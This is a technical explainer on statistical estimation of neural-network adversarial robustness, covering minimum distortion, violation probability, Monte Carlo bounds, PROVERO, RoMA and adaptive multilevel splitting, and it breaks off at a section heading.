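# Estimating Adversarial Robustness from Samples and Queries, and How the Estimates Fail

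## What robustness estimators measure and what access they need

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, usually a neural network, to keep its prediction when someone changes the input slightly. Networks that label images very accurately often lack it, and a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can flip the label. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. One can test a network's robustness by attacking it, which means searching for an adversarial example, or by trying to prove that none exists nearby. A robustness estimator instead evaluates the network at many sampled inputs and draws a statistical conclusion. This proves nothing about the network's internals but is feasible for networks far too large for a proof. Some estimators estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and others estimate the probability that a random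 change to the input produces one.

A small image is enough to define both. Take a greyscale picture of a handwritten 3, 28 pixels by 28, from MNIST, a standard collection of such digits. To the classifier it is a list x₀ of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier f returns ten scores, one for each digit, and predicts the class c with the highest score. Suppose that "3" scores 9.0, "8" scores 5.5 and every other digit scores less. The margin between the predicted class and another class j is

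g_j = f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀),

so the margin against "8" is 3.5. One evaluation of f at a chosen input is a query.

A perturbation δ is a list of 784 changes, one for each pixel, and its size depends on the norm. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Adding 0.1 to every pixel makes a faint haze with l∞ size 0.1 and l2 size 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in both norms. The haze is smaller than the one-pixel change in l∞ but larger in l2, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. The perturbation ball of radius ε contains every image within distance ε of x₀.

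### Distance and probability

The minimum distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

Δ_min = min { ‖δ‖ : the top-scoring class at x₀ + δ is not c }.

If the 3 has a minimum distortion of 0.08 in the l∞ norm, then some image that differs from it by at most 0.08 in each pixel gets another label, and no closer image does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, the best-known estimator of distance, to estimate this minimum distortion.

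The violation probability needs one more ingredient, a rule for drawing perturbed images at random. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, call this rule the input model. It is a probability distribution D, for example the uniform distribution over the ball of radius ε. They also define a score function, which compares the strongest wrong class with the original one:

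s(x) = max over j ≠ c of f_j(x) − f_c(x).

At the unperturbed 3 it equals 5.5 − 9.0 = −3.5, the smallest margin with its sign reversed. It rises as an image moves towards misclassification, and zero or more counts as misclassified. The violation probability is then

p = Pr[ s(X) ≥ 0 ], with X drawn from D.

Under a uniform input model, p is simply the share of the ball's volume that the classifier gets wrong.

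If the ball is smaller than the minimum distortion, p is zero. Otherwise, neither number determines the other, and they can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) draw such a pair in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, and a similar example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Place the input at the centre of a disc of radius 1. Classifier A is right everywhere within 0.6 of the centre and wrong everywhere beyond. Classifier B is wrong only in a five-degree wedge that starts 0.2 from the centre and runs to the edge. A has three times the minimum distortion of B, but it misclassifies 64% of the disc and B only about 1.3%. The effect is stronger in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.6 fills only about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ of a ball of radius 1, so a classifier like A would get practically every random sample wrong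 and still have the larger minimum distortion.

Baluta and colleagues care about the difference because of randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. After smoothing, B classifies the centre correctly and A does not. Anyone choosing a network to smooth should therefore go by probability and ignore distance. Outside such constructed cases, the two quantities often improve together. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models and found that training on adversarial examples usually improved both, whereas training for the probability alone gave up some worst-case robustness.

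### Bounds and estimates

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion. If an attack makes the model classify the 3 as an 8 with an l∞ change of 0.12, the minimum distortion is at most 0.12, and a better attack may lower that bound. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction. If the 3 also has a certificate at 0.03, its minimum distortion is between 0.03 and 0.12.

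A statistical estimate supplies neither bound by itself. CLEVER estimates a lower bound, and the estimate can be too high. Webb and colleagues object that it often exceeds distances at which attacks have already succeeded, though CLEVER's inventors dispute this. If a sample drawn to estimate the violation probability is misclassified, it is an adversarial example, so its distance from x₀ is a valid upper bound. But if ten thousand samples all keep the label "3", no lower bound follows, because adversarial examples may lie between the samples.

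The scoring rules of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification tools, reflect this distinction. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the network as a black box, and its author describes its verdicts of "no violation" as high-confidence but unsound. It finished last of seven, though it entered only nine of the 25 benchmarks.

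If certificates are so much stronger, why settle for estimates? The reason is cost. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fix every unit as on or off and the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that deciding whether such a network can violate even a simple property is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a violation exists. Establishing that none does is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026)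 spells out.)

Exact verification can take less work in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, because their search could ignore many of the units. Verifiers can also replace the exhaustive search with a faster approximation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that this sacrifices completeness, meaning that the verifiers fail to certify some inputs that are robust. The problems used to test verifiers are still modest in scale. One VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark involved proofs about two image transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, for colour images, with pixel changes of at most 1/255 and 100 seconds per image. The contest also included a network of 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that network perturbed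 only one pixel.

### What each query must return

Estimators need less access than a verifier does, but the amount varies among them. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by what the attacker knows about the system and what a query returns. The same distinctions apply to estimators.

The least informative response a model can return is a label alone. This is enough for plain random sampling, which only counts how often the label changes, and for PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues. PROVERO decides whether the violation probability is below a chosen threshold, with a chosen error tolerance and confidence. It needs only independent samples and a yes or no for each, so it works even on networks whose output is random.

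Multilevel splitting, the method used by Webb and colleagues, requires the model's raw scores because it keeps the samples that have come closest to misclassification and explores onward from them. Labels alone don't show which of two correctly classified images is closer. Class probabilities are usually enough, since for the standard softmax output the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two raw scores, though rounding in the reported probabilities can make this difference inaccurate.

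CLEVER needs the gradient of the margin at each sampled image, which is the rate at which the margin changes as each pixel changes. From these gradients it estimates how fast the margin can fall within the ball, and hence how far an image can move before the margin might reach zero. The gradients are computed by backpropagation, which requires access to the network itself. In a follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore call it a white-box tool for designers who know how their network processes an input.

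The label is right about CLEVER's access but a little misleading about its method. A verifier works through the weights layer by layer, whereas CLEVER treats the network as a function to sample, with each query returning a gradient as well as scores. Two networks with quite different internals but identical outputs and gradients on the ball would therefore have the same CLEVER score, up to sampling error. In principle, CLEVER could even replace backpropagation by nudging each pixel in turn, which would take 785 score queries for one gradient of the 3. CLEVER's inventors reject that use because small differences between scores cause numerical problems that backpropagation avoids.

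The quantity being estimated does not fully determine the access an estimator needs. Zhao's (2025) survey, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, also lists white-box estimators of the violation probability. One uses gradients to guide its sampling, and another, PROVEN, propagates linear bounds through the layers and so needs the weights.

### Random noise or a searching adversary

Which of the two quantities to use depends mainly on where the perturbations come from. Noise from a camera sensor doesn't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker searches for a change that makes the classifier fail.

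Webb and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to argue for estimating the probability of a violation. The car's vision network will almost certainly have some adversarial examples, so a verdict of "not robust" does not help the manufacturer decide whether to deploy it. Even if the network were perfectly robust, proving it would be infeasible. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that violations are rarer than an agreed threshold. Minimum distortion does not help with the deployment decision because it carries little information about how common adversarial examples are.

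Zhao adds an argument from safety engineering, where standards limit failures per hour or per demand. A violation probability can be used to calculate these rates. If a camera reads digits at 30 frames a second and each frame independently has a violation probability of one in a million, it will misread a digit about once every nine hours. A minimum distortion of 0.08 can't be converted into a failure rate in this way. Zhao therefore associates worst-case robustness with security and violation probability with safety, and considers worst-case evaluation often unnecessary for large models in benign settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends the point to training, where requiring robustness to most perturbations, rather than all, avoids much of the conservatism of the worst case.

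All this assumes that nobody is searching for counterexamples. Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that their method can miss counterexamples that occupy too little of the ball. Rarity is poor protection against an attacker who can use the result of each query to choose the next. For this reason, according to NIST, recent attacks that see only a model's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A violation probability of one in a billion would reassure an engineer worried about sensor noise, but it would not show that such an attack must fail.

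Real attacks don't closely resemble either random noise or optimised perturbations that are small in the l2 or l∞ norm. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Such changes are not random noise, and they are not necessarily small in either norm.

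The harder problem for probabilistic estimates is choosing the input model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, observe that the true distribution of perturbations is rarely known, and that the uniform and Gaussian models in the literature are only illustrations. The nine-hour figure above depends on the assumption that the camera's noise follows the chosen model. Their remedy is to take the lowest robustness over a set of admissible input models. They prove that the result never exceeds the robustness under any single model in the set, and never falls below worst-case robustness. The fewer restrictions an assessor can justify placing on the noise, the closer the result comes to worst-case robustness. If the only restriction is the radius of the ball, the set includes models that put all their probability on one perturbation, and the result equals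 worst-case robustness.

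## Plain random sampling and the cost of small probabilities

The most direct way to estimate a violation probability is to draw perturbed images from the input model, run the classifier on each and count the failures, meaning the images it gets wrong. With K failures in N images, the estimate is

p̂ = K / N.

This is the Monte Carlo estimate. An image adds 1 to the count if the classifier fails on it and 0 otherwise, so each contribution has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent contributions leaves the mean at p and divides the variance by N. The relative error, which is the standard deviation of p̂ divided by p, is therefore

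√( p(1 − p)/N ) / p = √( (1 − p)/(Np) ) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

N samples produce Np failures on average, where p is the probability of failure. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p samples. If p is 10⁻⁶, that is about 10⁸ queries. Baluta and colleagues report 0.003 seconds per query for large image classifiers, and at that speed 10⁸ queries take three and a half days for a single image. If p is 10⁻⁹, the estimate needs about 10¹¹ queries, which take more than nine years.

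Relative error is needed because, with an absolute tolerance of 0.001, an estimate of zero would count as accurate for every p below 0.001, whether p was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that plain sampling usually returns zero when p is tiny. With 10,000 samples and a p of 10⁻⁶, about 99 runs in 100 will contain no failures.

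Plain sampling has one great strength. Beck and Zuev (2015), writing about engineering failures such as those of bridges and aircraft in *Rare Event Simulation*, note that its accuracy depends on neither the number of dimensions nor the shape of the failure region. For a given number of samples, only the total probability of the misclassified perturbations matters, whether the image has 784 pixels or 150,000 and whether those perturbations form one region or a thousand thin ones. Faster methods tend to lose some of this advantage. Importance sampling draws more often from places where failures seem likely and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate, but Beck and Zuev warn that a badly chosen sampling distribution gives a very poor estimate.

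### When no sample fails

A run without failures still carries information. If the violation probability is p, the chance that all N samples keep their label is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/N.

If N random samples produce no failures, then p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because any larger p would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Ten thousand samples without a failure put p below 0.0003. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes three million, far fewer than the 10⁸ needed to estimate a probability of that size.

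The usual textbook interval, p̂ plus or minus two estimated standard deviations, fails here. With no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the point p = 0. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, therefore recommend using the exact binomial distribution, but their example is flawed. They report that, for two failures in 30 samples, the exact test and a common approximation disagree about whether p exceeds 1%. But they use the exact test to check for evidence that p is below 1%, and the approximation to check for evidence that it is above. The two agree when both are used to check for evidence that p is above 1%, since at p = 1% two or more failures in 30 samples would occur only 3.6% of the time. The paper's more practical warning is about sample size. It mentions earlier work that judged each image on 100 samples, and even no failures in 100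 samples is consistent with a violation probability of 3%.

The 3/N bound holds when N is fixed in advance and the samples are drawn independently from the stated input model. It doesn't hold if a tester retrains the network after each failure, tests it again on the same samples, and reports only the run that eventually has no failures. The 95% confidence applies to each image separately, so with a thousand images, about 50 of the bounds could be wrong.

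Under those conditions, 3/N is a valid bound on p. It gives no information about the minimum distortion, because adversarial examples close to the original image can fill too little of the ball for a sample of any practical size to include one.

### Testing against a threshold

Often nobody needs the value of p, only whether it is small enough. Call the largest acceptable value the critical probability, p_c. PROVERO, the tool by Baluta and colleagues, takes p_c, a tolerance η and an error probability α, and gives two guarantees:

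- if p ≤ p_c, it returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − α;
- if p > p_c + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − α.

If p is between p_c and p_c + η, either answer is allowed. A "yes" is therefore evidence that p is below p_c + η, which can be much weaker than evidence that p is below p_c if η is larger than p_c.

The guarantees rest on Chernoff bounds, which limit the chance that an observed failure rate strays from the true one by t or more:

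Pr[ p̂ ≥ p + t ] ≤ exp( −Nt²/3p ) and Pr[ p̂ ≤ p − t ] ≤ exp( −Nt²/2p ).

(The first needs t ≤ p, a condition that Baluta and colleagues leave out. The dangerous mistake, accepting an unsafe classifier, depends on the second, which needs no such condition.)

The obvious procedure is to estimate p to within η/2 and compare the result with p_c + η/2. Since p could be anything up to 1, the Chernoff bound requires 12 ln(1/α)/η² samples. In PROVERO's example, p_c is 0.1, η is 0.001 and α is 0.01, so the procedure needs more than 55 million samples. A 152-layer network that takes 71 milliseconds per image would need over 1,083 hours of GPU time to process them.

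Most of this effort is wasted if p is nowhere near 0.1. Suppose it is really 0.3. PROVERO exploits the gap by asking easier questions first. Its basic test takes two values, θ₁ < θ₂, and decides whether p is below the first or above the second, using

N = ( √(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂) )² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/α)

samples. At 99% confidence, telling 0.15 from 0.25 takes about 900 samples, while telling 0.1 from 0.101 takes 4.6 million.

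So PROVERO starts with wide intervals on either side of the threshold. If a test on the lower side shows that p is below θ₁, then p is also below p_c and the answer is "yes". If a test on the upper side shows that p is above θ₂, the answer is "no". If neither test gives an answer, PROVERO halves the intervals towards the threshold and tries again. It runs the test between p_c and p_c + η, which needs many samples, only as a last resort. Each extra test adds a chance of error, so PROVERO divides α among the largest number of tests it might need. In the example with p = 0.3, it answers "no" after 4,246 samples.

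Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks and five large ImageNet networks. On the MNIST networks, it used 27 times fewer samples than direct estimation when p_c and η were both 0.01, and 687 times fewer when p_c was 0.0001 and η was 0.001. On the ImageNet networks, it used about 74 times fewer when both were 0.001.

These figures overstate the method's savings, because the baseline uses more samples than it needs to. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound, limits each of the two errors to exp(−2Nt²) whatever p is. With it, direct estimation needs 2 ln(1/α)/η² samples, a sixth as many, or about 9 million in the example above. An ordinary test built around the threshold can need even fewer. In the setting with the 687-fold saving, PROVERO used about 80,000 samples per image on average. A tester could instead draw 11,000 samples and answer "yes" if at most four of them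 fail. By the binomial distribution, both error probabilities are then below 1%, the same guarantee required of PROVERO. The adaptive search is worth using when p is far from the threshold and η is narrow, as in the example with p = 0.3, where a fixed test would need around two million samples.

PROVERO is more impressive for the range of networks it can handle than for how few samples it uses. It gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases on the MNIST networks and more than 98% on the ImageNet networks. The verifier ERAN timed out on all five ImageNet networks, and on MNIST it was inconclusive for over half the inputs once the l∞ radius exceeded 0.05. But a "yes" from PROVERO is weaker than a proof from ERAN, because at p_c = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, up to 0.11% of the ball could still be adversarial.

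Baluta and colleagues also tested one network with random output. It used PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside the network and certifies a safe radius for each image. PROVERO accepted the network at a threshold of 1% even at five times the certified radius. This doesn't show that the certificate is too cautious, because the certificate rules out every adversarial example, while PROVERO allows a few.

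### What adversarial hardness tracks

Baluta and colleagues turn a probability into a distance by running PROVERO at one radius after another. Their adversarial hardness is the largest radius at which PROVERO still returns "yes", with p_c and η both set to 0.001. They compared it with the distortions found by two standard gradient-based attacks, PGD in the l∞ norm and C&W in the l2 norm. The correlation, measured on 25 images per network, averaged 0.858 for PGD and 0.844 for C&W. It varied a lot between networks, from 0.39 to 0.99 for C&W.

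This is good evidence that, within one network, the images on which random noise causes failures sooner are also those that attacks break with smaller changes. That is useful when the gradients needed for the attacks are unavailable.

The correlation does not show that hardness is close to the minimum distortion, because correlation ignores scale. Baluta and colleagues caution that the two quantities differ. Suppose the boundary between "3" and "8" is flat near every image. In 784 dimensions, a random point in an l2 ball of radius r typically moves only about r/28 towards the boundary, so one sample in a thousand crosses it only when r is about nine times the distance to the boundary. Hardness would then be about nine times the minimum distortion on every image, and the correlation would be 1.

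The correlation is also limited because the attack distortions are only upper bounds on the minimum distortion, and because it covers only the cases in which the attacks succeeded. The comparison would therefore exclude a network that defeats both attacks without being robust, which is the kind of network for which an independent measure would be most useful.

Baluta and colleagues also suggest using hardness to compare two networks, but they measured their correlations across images within a network, and the relation may differ between networks. The trade-off found by Zhang and colleagues suggests that training can change it. Using hardness to rank a network trained for the probability alone against one trained on adversarial examples could therefore easily mislead.

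### Fitting a curve to the scores

Counting failures ignores the scores. A curve fitted to the scores can be used to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to have appeared in the sample, but the estimate may be unreliable.

RoMA does this. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, perturb an image at random and record, for each sample, the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. They fit a normal distribution to these values and calculate how much of it lies above a threshold, such as 60%. (The result is not quite the violation probability, because a wrong label with a confidence below 60% doesn't count as a failure.)

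Their worked example uses a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and 10,000 perturbed copies of one image. The network's highest confidence in a wrong class averaged 0.499 across the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The normal curve gives a 95.91% chance of staying below that threshold. Extrapolation was unnecessary because about 400 of the 10,000 samples should have crossed the threshold, enough to estimate the failure rate to within 5% by counting.

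Levy and Katz found that the scores were normally distributed for only 1,282 of 10,000 test images. For the others, they apply a Box-Cox transformation, which raises each score to a power chosen to make the distribution as close to normal as possible, and then test again. If the transformed scores also fail the test, RoMA gives no estimate. With 1,000 samples per image, it produced an estimate for about 90% of images, and the average estimated failure rates ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats.

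The Anderson–Darling normality test can detect a poor fit where there are samples, but it can't check the curve beyond them. It therefore can't guarantee soundness, although Levy and Katz argue that it makes RoMA's results sound by preventing the method from treating a non-normal distribution as normal.

Suppose 1,000 samples of the score function s have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 1, and pass every test of normality. The failure threshold, s = 0, is five standard deviations above the mean, so the fitted normal curve gives a failure probability of p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the scores are normal, this estimate is very good for 1,000 samples. Sampling error in the mean and standard deviation gives a 95% interval from roughly 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, whereas counting failures would take about 350 million queries to reach a relative error of 10%.

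Distributions that differ only in the tail can produce the same 1,000 scores but have very different values of p. If one perturbation in 10,000 falls in a separate region where the classifier fails, the true p is about 10⁻⁴, some 350 times the fitted value of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Yet nine times out of ten the 1,000 samples contain no such perturbation, and neither the fit nor the test detects the region. If instead the scores can never rise more than four standard deviations above their mean, p is zero, and 97% of the time the samples would look the same as before. The clean-run bound of 3/N, which is 0.003 here, is much weaker than the fitted estimate but holds whether p is zero, 3 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁴.

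In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators rely on RoMA at much smaller probabilities. An authority would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of perturbations, and RoMA would provide the certificate. Their example is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹, borrowed from aviation. They acknowledge that RoMA's reliance on normally distributed scores is the most critical threat to the method. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of perturbations until the scores pass the normality test, but this chooses the range to suit the estimator, and the range should reflect the noise that the car will meet.

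The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failure rates of around 6%, far above 10⁻⁹. In a check on typing errors in text given to language models, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were close even though the scores failed the normality test. But failure rates of this size are well inside the range that the samples cover, and a curve that fits there can be wrong by orders of magnitude at 10⁻⁹.

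To extend the estimate from one image to a whole class, *gRoMA* (2023) averages RoMA's results over sampled images of the class and adds an error term from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance, but an error of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2 × 10¹⁸, images. Even with that many images, the error term accounts only for the choice of images, not for mistakes in the fitted tails.

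Curve-fitting is more reliable when the quantity of interest lies within the range of the data. In *Robustness Margin* (2025), Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues proposed summarising a network by a quantile of its minimum distortions across images. The 5% quantile, for example, is the radius within which 95% of correctly classified images are robust. Collecting these data takes more computation than querying the network, because a complete verifier has to find the minimum distortion for each image.

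They calculate a confidence interval for the quantile in two ways. The non-parametric method sorts the distances and uses the binomial distribution to choose two of them as the ends of the interval. For the 5% quantile and 200 images, these are the 5th and 17th smallest. The parametric method assumes that the logarithms of the distances are normally distributed. In tests on three MNIST networks, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took about 100 images with the parametric method and about 200 with the non-parametric one. With too few images, the comparison was usually inconclusive and seldom favored the wrong network under either method.

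The clean-run calculation shows why the non-parametric interval did badly with fewer than 20 images. Even with 20, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all the distances lie above the true 5% quantile, in which case even the smallest is too high to serve as a lower limit. Reducing this chance below 2.5% takes 72 images. The log-normal assumption avoids the problem by filling in the part of the distribution that the sample missed. It fills in little for a 5% quantile, and Kielhöfer and colleagues could check the result against intervals from 850 samples, but an estimate of a one-in-a-million quantile would depend almost entirely on the assumption.

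Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add Gaussian noise to a test set many times and, without fitting a tail, find the level that the network's average error stays below in 95% of the repetitions. This works for any network, but the number of repetitions limits how rare an event it can measure, and an average over the test set can hide a failure on a single image. To estimate probabilities far below 1/N without guessing the shape of the tail, an estimator needs samples from the tail, which multilevel splitting is designed to supply.

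## Adaptive multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting searches for rare misclassifications in stages. Each stage keeps the perturbed images closest to misclassification and generates new ones from them. The product of the fractions kept at each stage estimates the violation probability.

Splitting comes from nuclear physics, where Kahn and Harris described it in *Estimation of Particle Transmission by Random Sampling* (1951). A thick shield stops nearly every particle, so direct simulation uses almost all its computation on particles that never get through. Splitting replaces each particle that gets deep into the shield with several copies, which continue separately, each with a proportionally smaller weight. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces the idea to earlier, unpublished work by John von Neumann in the Manhattan Project,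 and notes that it was more or less forgotten until the 1990s.

In early versions, someone had to choose the stages in advance. In the 2000s several groups found ways to set them during the run, and the 2020 paper credits the modern adaptive form to Cérou and Guyader (2007). Webb and colleagues then adapted the method to neural networks and added a stopping rule for classifiers that have no failures.

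### The product formula

Choose a rising series of score levels, −∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K = 0. An image that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the violation probability is exactly

p = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K, where P_k = Pr[ s(X) ≥ L_k | s(X) ≥ L_{k−1} ].

Each factor is the probability that an image at one level also reaches the next. Ten factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻¹⁰, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each one.

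The formula holds for any levels, but using it raises two practical problems. First, if the levels are too far apart, some of the factors are probabilities of rare events, and the levels are hard to space well because nobody knows in advance how the scores are distributed. Second, estimating P₂ requires images drawn from the input model conditional on scoring at least L₁, and there is no direct way to draw them. Drawing fresh images and discarding those that score too low would take 1,000 queries per image by the third level and a billion by the ninth, and splitting is meant to avoid needing so many queries.

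### The algorithm step by step

Webb and colleagues' algorithm has four settings: the number of particles N, the fraction ρ to keep at each level, the number of moves M, and a floor P_min.

1. Draw N images from the input model. These are the particles.
2. Query the classifier at each particle and rank the particles by score.
3. Set the next level at the score of the particle ranked ρN from the top, or at zero if that score is positive. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is the 1,000th highest score.
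4. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of particles at or above the level. If the result is below P_min, stop and return zero.
5. Discard the particles below the level and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
6. Move each particle M times at random, refusing any move that would take it below the level.
7. If the level is zero, stop and return the running estimate together with the particles, all of which the classifier gets wrong. Otherwise go back to step 2.

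Ranking the particles solves the first problem. Unless scores tie, the share in step 4 is ρ in every round except the last, when the level is capped at zero and a larger share may have passed it. Sampling error then affects the levels, and therefore the number of rounds.

The moves solve the second problem. Copying alone would not work because it adds no new images. With 10,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, the second round would contain only 1,000 different images, the third 100 and the fourth 10, and soon every particle would be a copy of the same image.

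The moves follow the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to sample from a distribution that one can't draw from directly. Under the uniform input model, the algorithm takes a particle at image x and proposes a new image x′ by adding a small random change to every pixel. The particle moves to x′ if x′ is in the ball and scores at least L_k. Otherwise it stays at x, and the attempt still counts as one of its M moves.

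The survivors of step 5 are already spread evenly over all the images in the ball that score at least L_k, since they are the particles from the previous level that scored high enough. The moves preserve this distribution while they separate the copies. A step from one such image to another is exactly as likely as the step back, so when the particles are evenly spread, on average as many enter any part of the region as leave it.

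For other input models, where some perturbations are likelier than others, the method accepts a proposal only some of the time. If D(x) is the density of the input model and g(x′ | x) the density for proposing x′ from x, it accepts an x′ that scores at least L_k with probability

min{ 1, D(x′) g(x | x′) / ( D(x) g(x′ | x) ) }.

Only a ratio of densities appears here. The density of the restricted distribution also contains a constant, one divided by the probability of reaching L_k, which is the same for both images and cancels. The ratio can therefore be computed without knowing that probability, which is what the algorithm is used to estimate.

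Guyader's 2016 slides, *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, explain that if the steps are too large, the algorithm rejects most of them, and if the steps are too small, the particles barely move. Webb and colleagues tune the step size separately for each particle. They halve it if fewer than 23.4% of the particle's proposals were accepted, and increase it by 2% if more were. They also move every particle at every level, whereas the version they started from moved only the new copies.

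### A worked example

This example returns to the handwritten 3 and uses invented scores. The image scores −3.5 before any perturbation, and the algorithm runs with N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1.

| Round | 100th highest score | Level | Share at or above it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | −2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.00024 |

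In round 1, the best 100 of the 1,000 random images score −2.6 or more. The algorithm discards the other 900, refills the set with copies of the 100, and moves all 1,000 within the part of the ball where the score is at least −2.6. In round 2, the best 100 score −1.5 or more, and so on. In round 4, the 100th highest score is positive, so the algorithm sets the level to zero. Of the 1,000 images, 240 reach that level, and the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.24 = 0.00024. A single batch of 1,000 plain samples would contain no failures about four times in five.

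Plain sampling would still have been the better choice here. With 1,000 moves per particle, the three rounds of moving that the estimate depends on take about three million queries. Under ideal conditions the result has a relative error of 17%, which plain sampling would match with about 138,000 queries. Splitting saves queries only when failures are much rarer than this.

### Accuracy and cost

Suppose that the particles at each level were independent draws from the right distribution. Each factor would then have a relative variance of (1 − P_k)/(N P_k), by the same calculation as for plain sampling. When several independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances add up, as long as they are small:

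Var(p̂)/p² ≈ (1/N) × Σ (1 − P_k)/P_k.

Guyader uses this sum to show that the levels should make all the factors equal. For example, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁴ as the product of two factors of 0.01 gives a relative variance of 198/N, while using factors of 0.1 and 0.001 gives 1,008/N.

Let p be 10⁻¹⁰, with N = 10⁴, ρ = 0.1 and M = 1,000. Each of the ten levels adds 9/N to the relative variance, for a total of 90/10⁴ and a relative error of about 9.5%. Each level takes N × M = 10⁷ queries, which makes 10⁸ in all, or slightly fewer because the algorithm can reject a step out of the ball without a query. Plain sampling needs about 1.1 × 10¹² queries for the same relative error. At 0.003 seconds per query, the speed used earlier for plain sampling, splitting would take about three and a half days and plain sampling about 106 years.

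The gap widens quickly as p falls. For a fixed relative error, plain sampling needs computation proportional to 1/p, while splitting needs computation proportional to the square of the number of levels. Lowering p from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ therefore multiplies the computation by four for splitting and by ten billion for plain sampling. With 1,000 moves per particle and ρ = 0.1, the two methods need the same amount of computation when p is about four in a million.

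Keeping more particles at each level reduces the variance but adds levels. With ρ = 0.5, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ has a relative variance of about 33/N instead of 90/N, but takes 33 rounds instead of ten, and overall it costs about a fifth more for the same accuracy. (The variance is lowest if the algorithm replaces only one particle, or a small fixed number, at a time. It then approaches ln(1/p)/N, or 23/N here, as Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) prove in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*.)

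All these figures are best cases. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, analyse the version with Metropolis–Hastings moves in the limit of many particles. They find that setting the levels during the run is as accurate as knowing the best levels beforehand, and adds only a little time for sorting. But the variance is higher than the ideal whenever a particle's chance of eventually reaching misclassification still depends on where it was before its moves. If a survivor is in a part of the ball from which misclassification is easier to reach, and its copies stay close to it, the estimate depends heavily on how many such survivors there happened to be.

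The size of these terms depends on the score as well as the number of moves. *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (Cérou, Martel and Rousset, 2022) studies splitting for random processes and describes the choice of score as the main bottleneck on efficiency. With a classifier there is usually little choice, because the score comes from the network under test.

### When the estimate is unbiased

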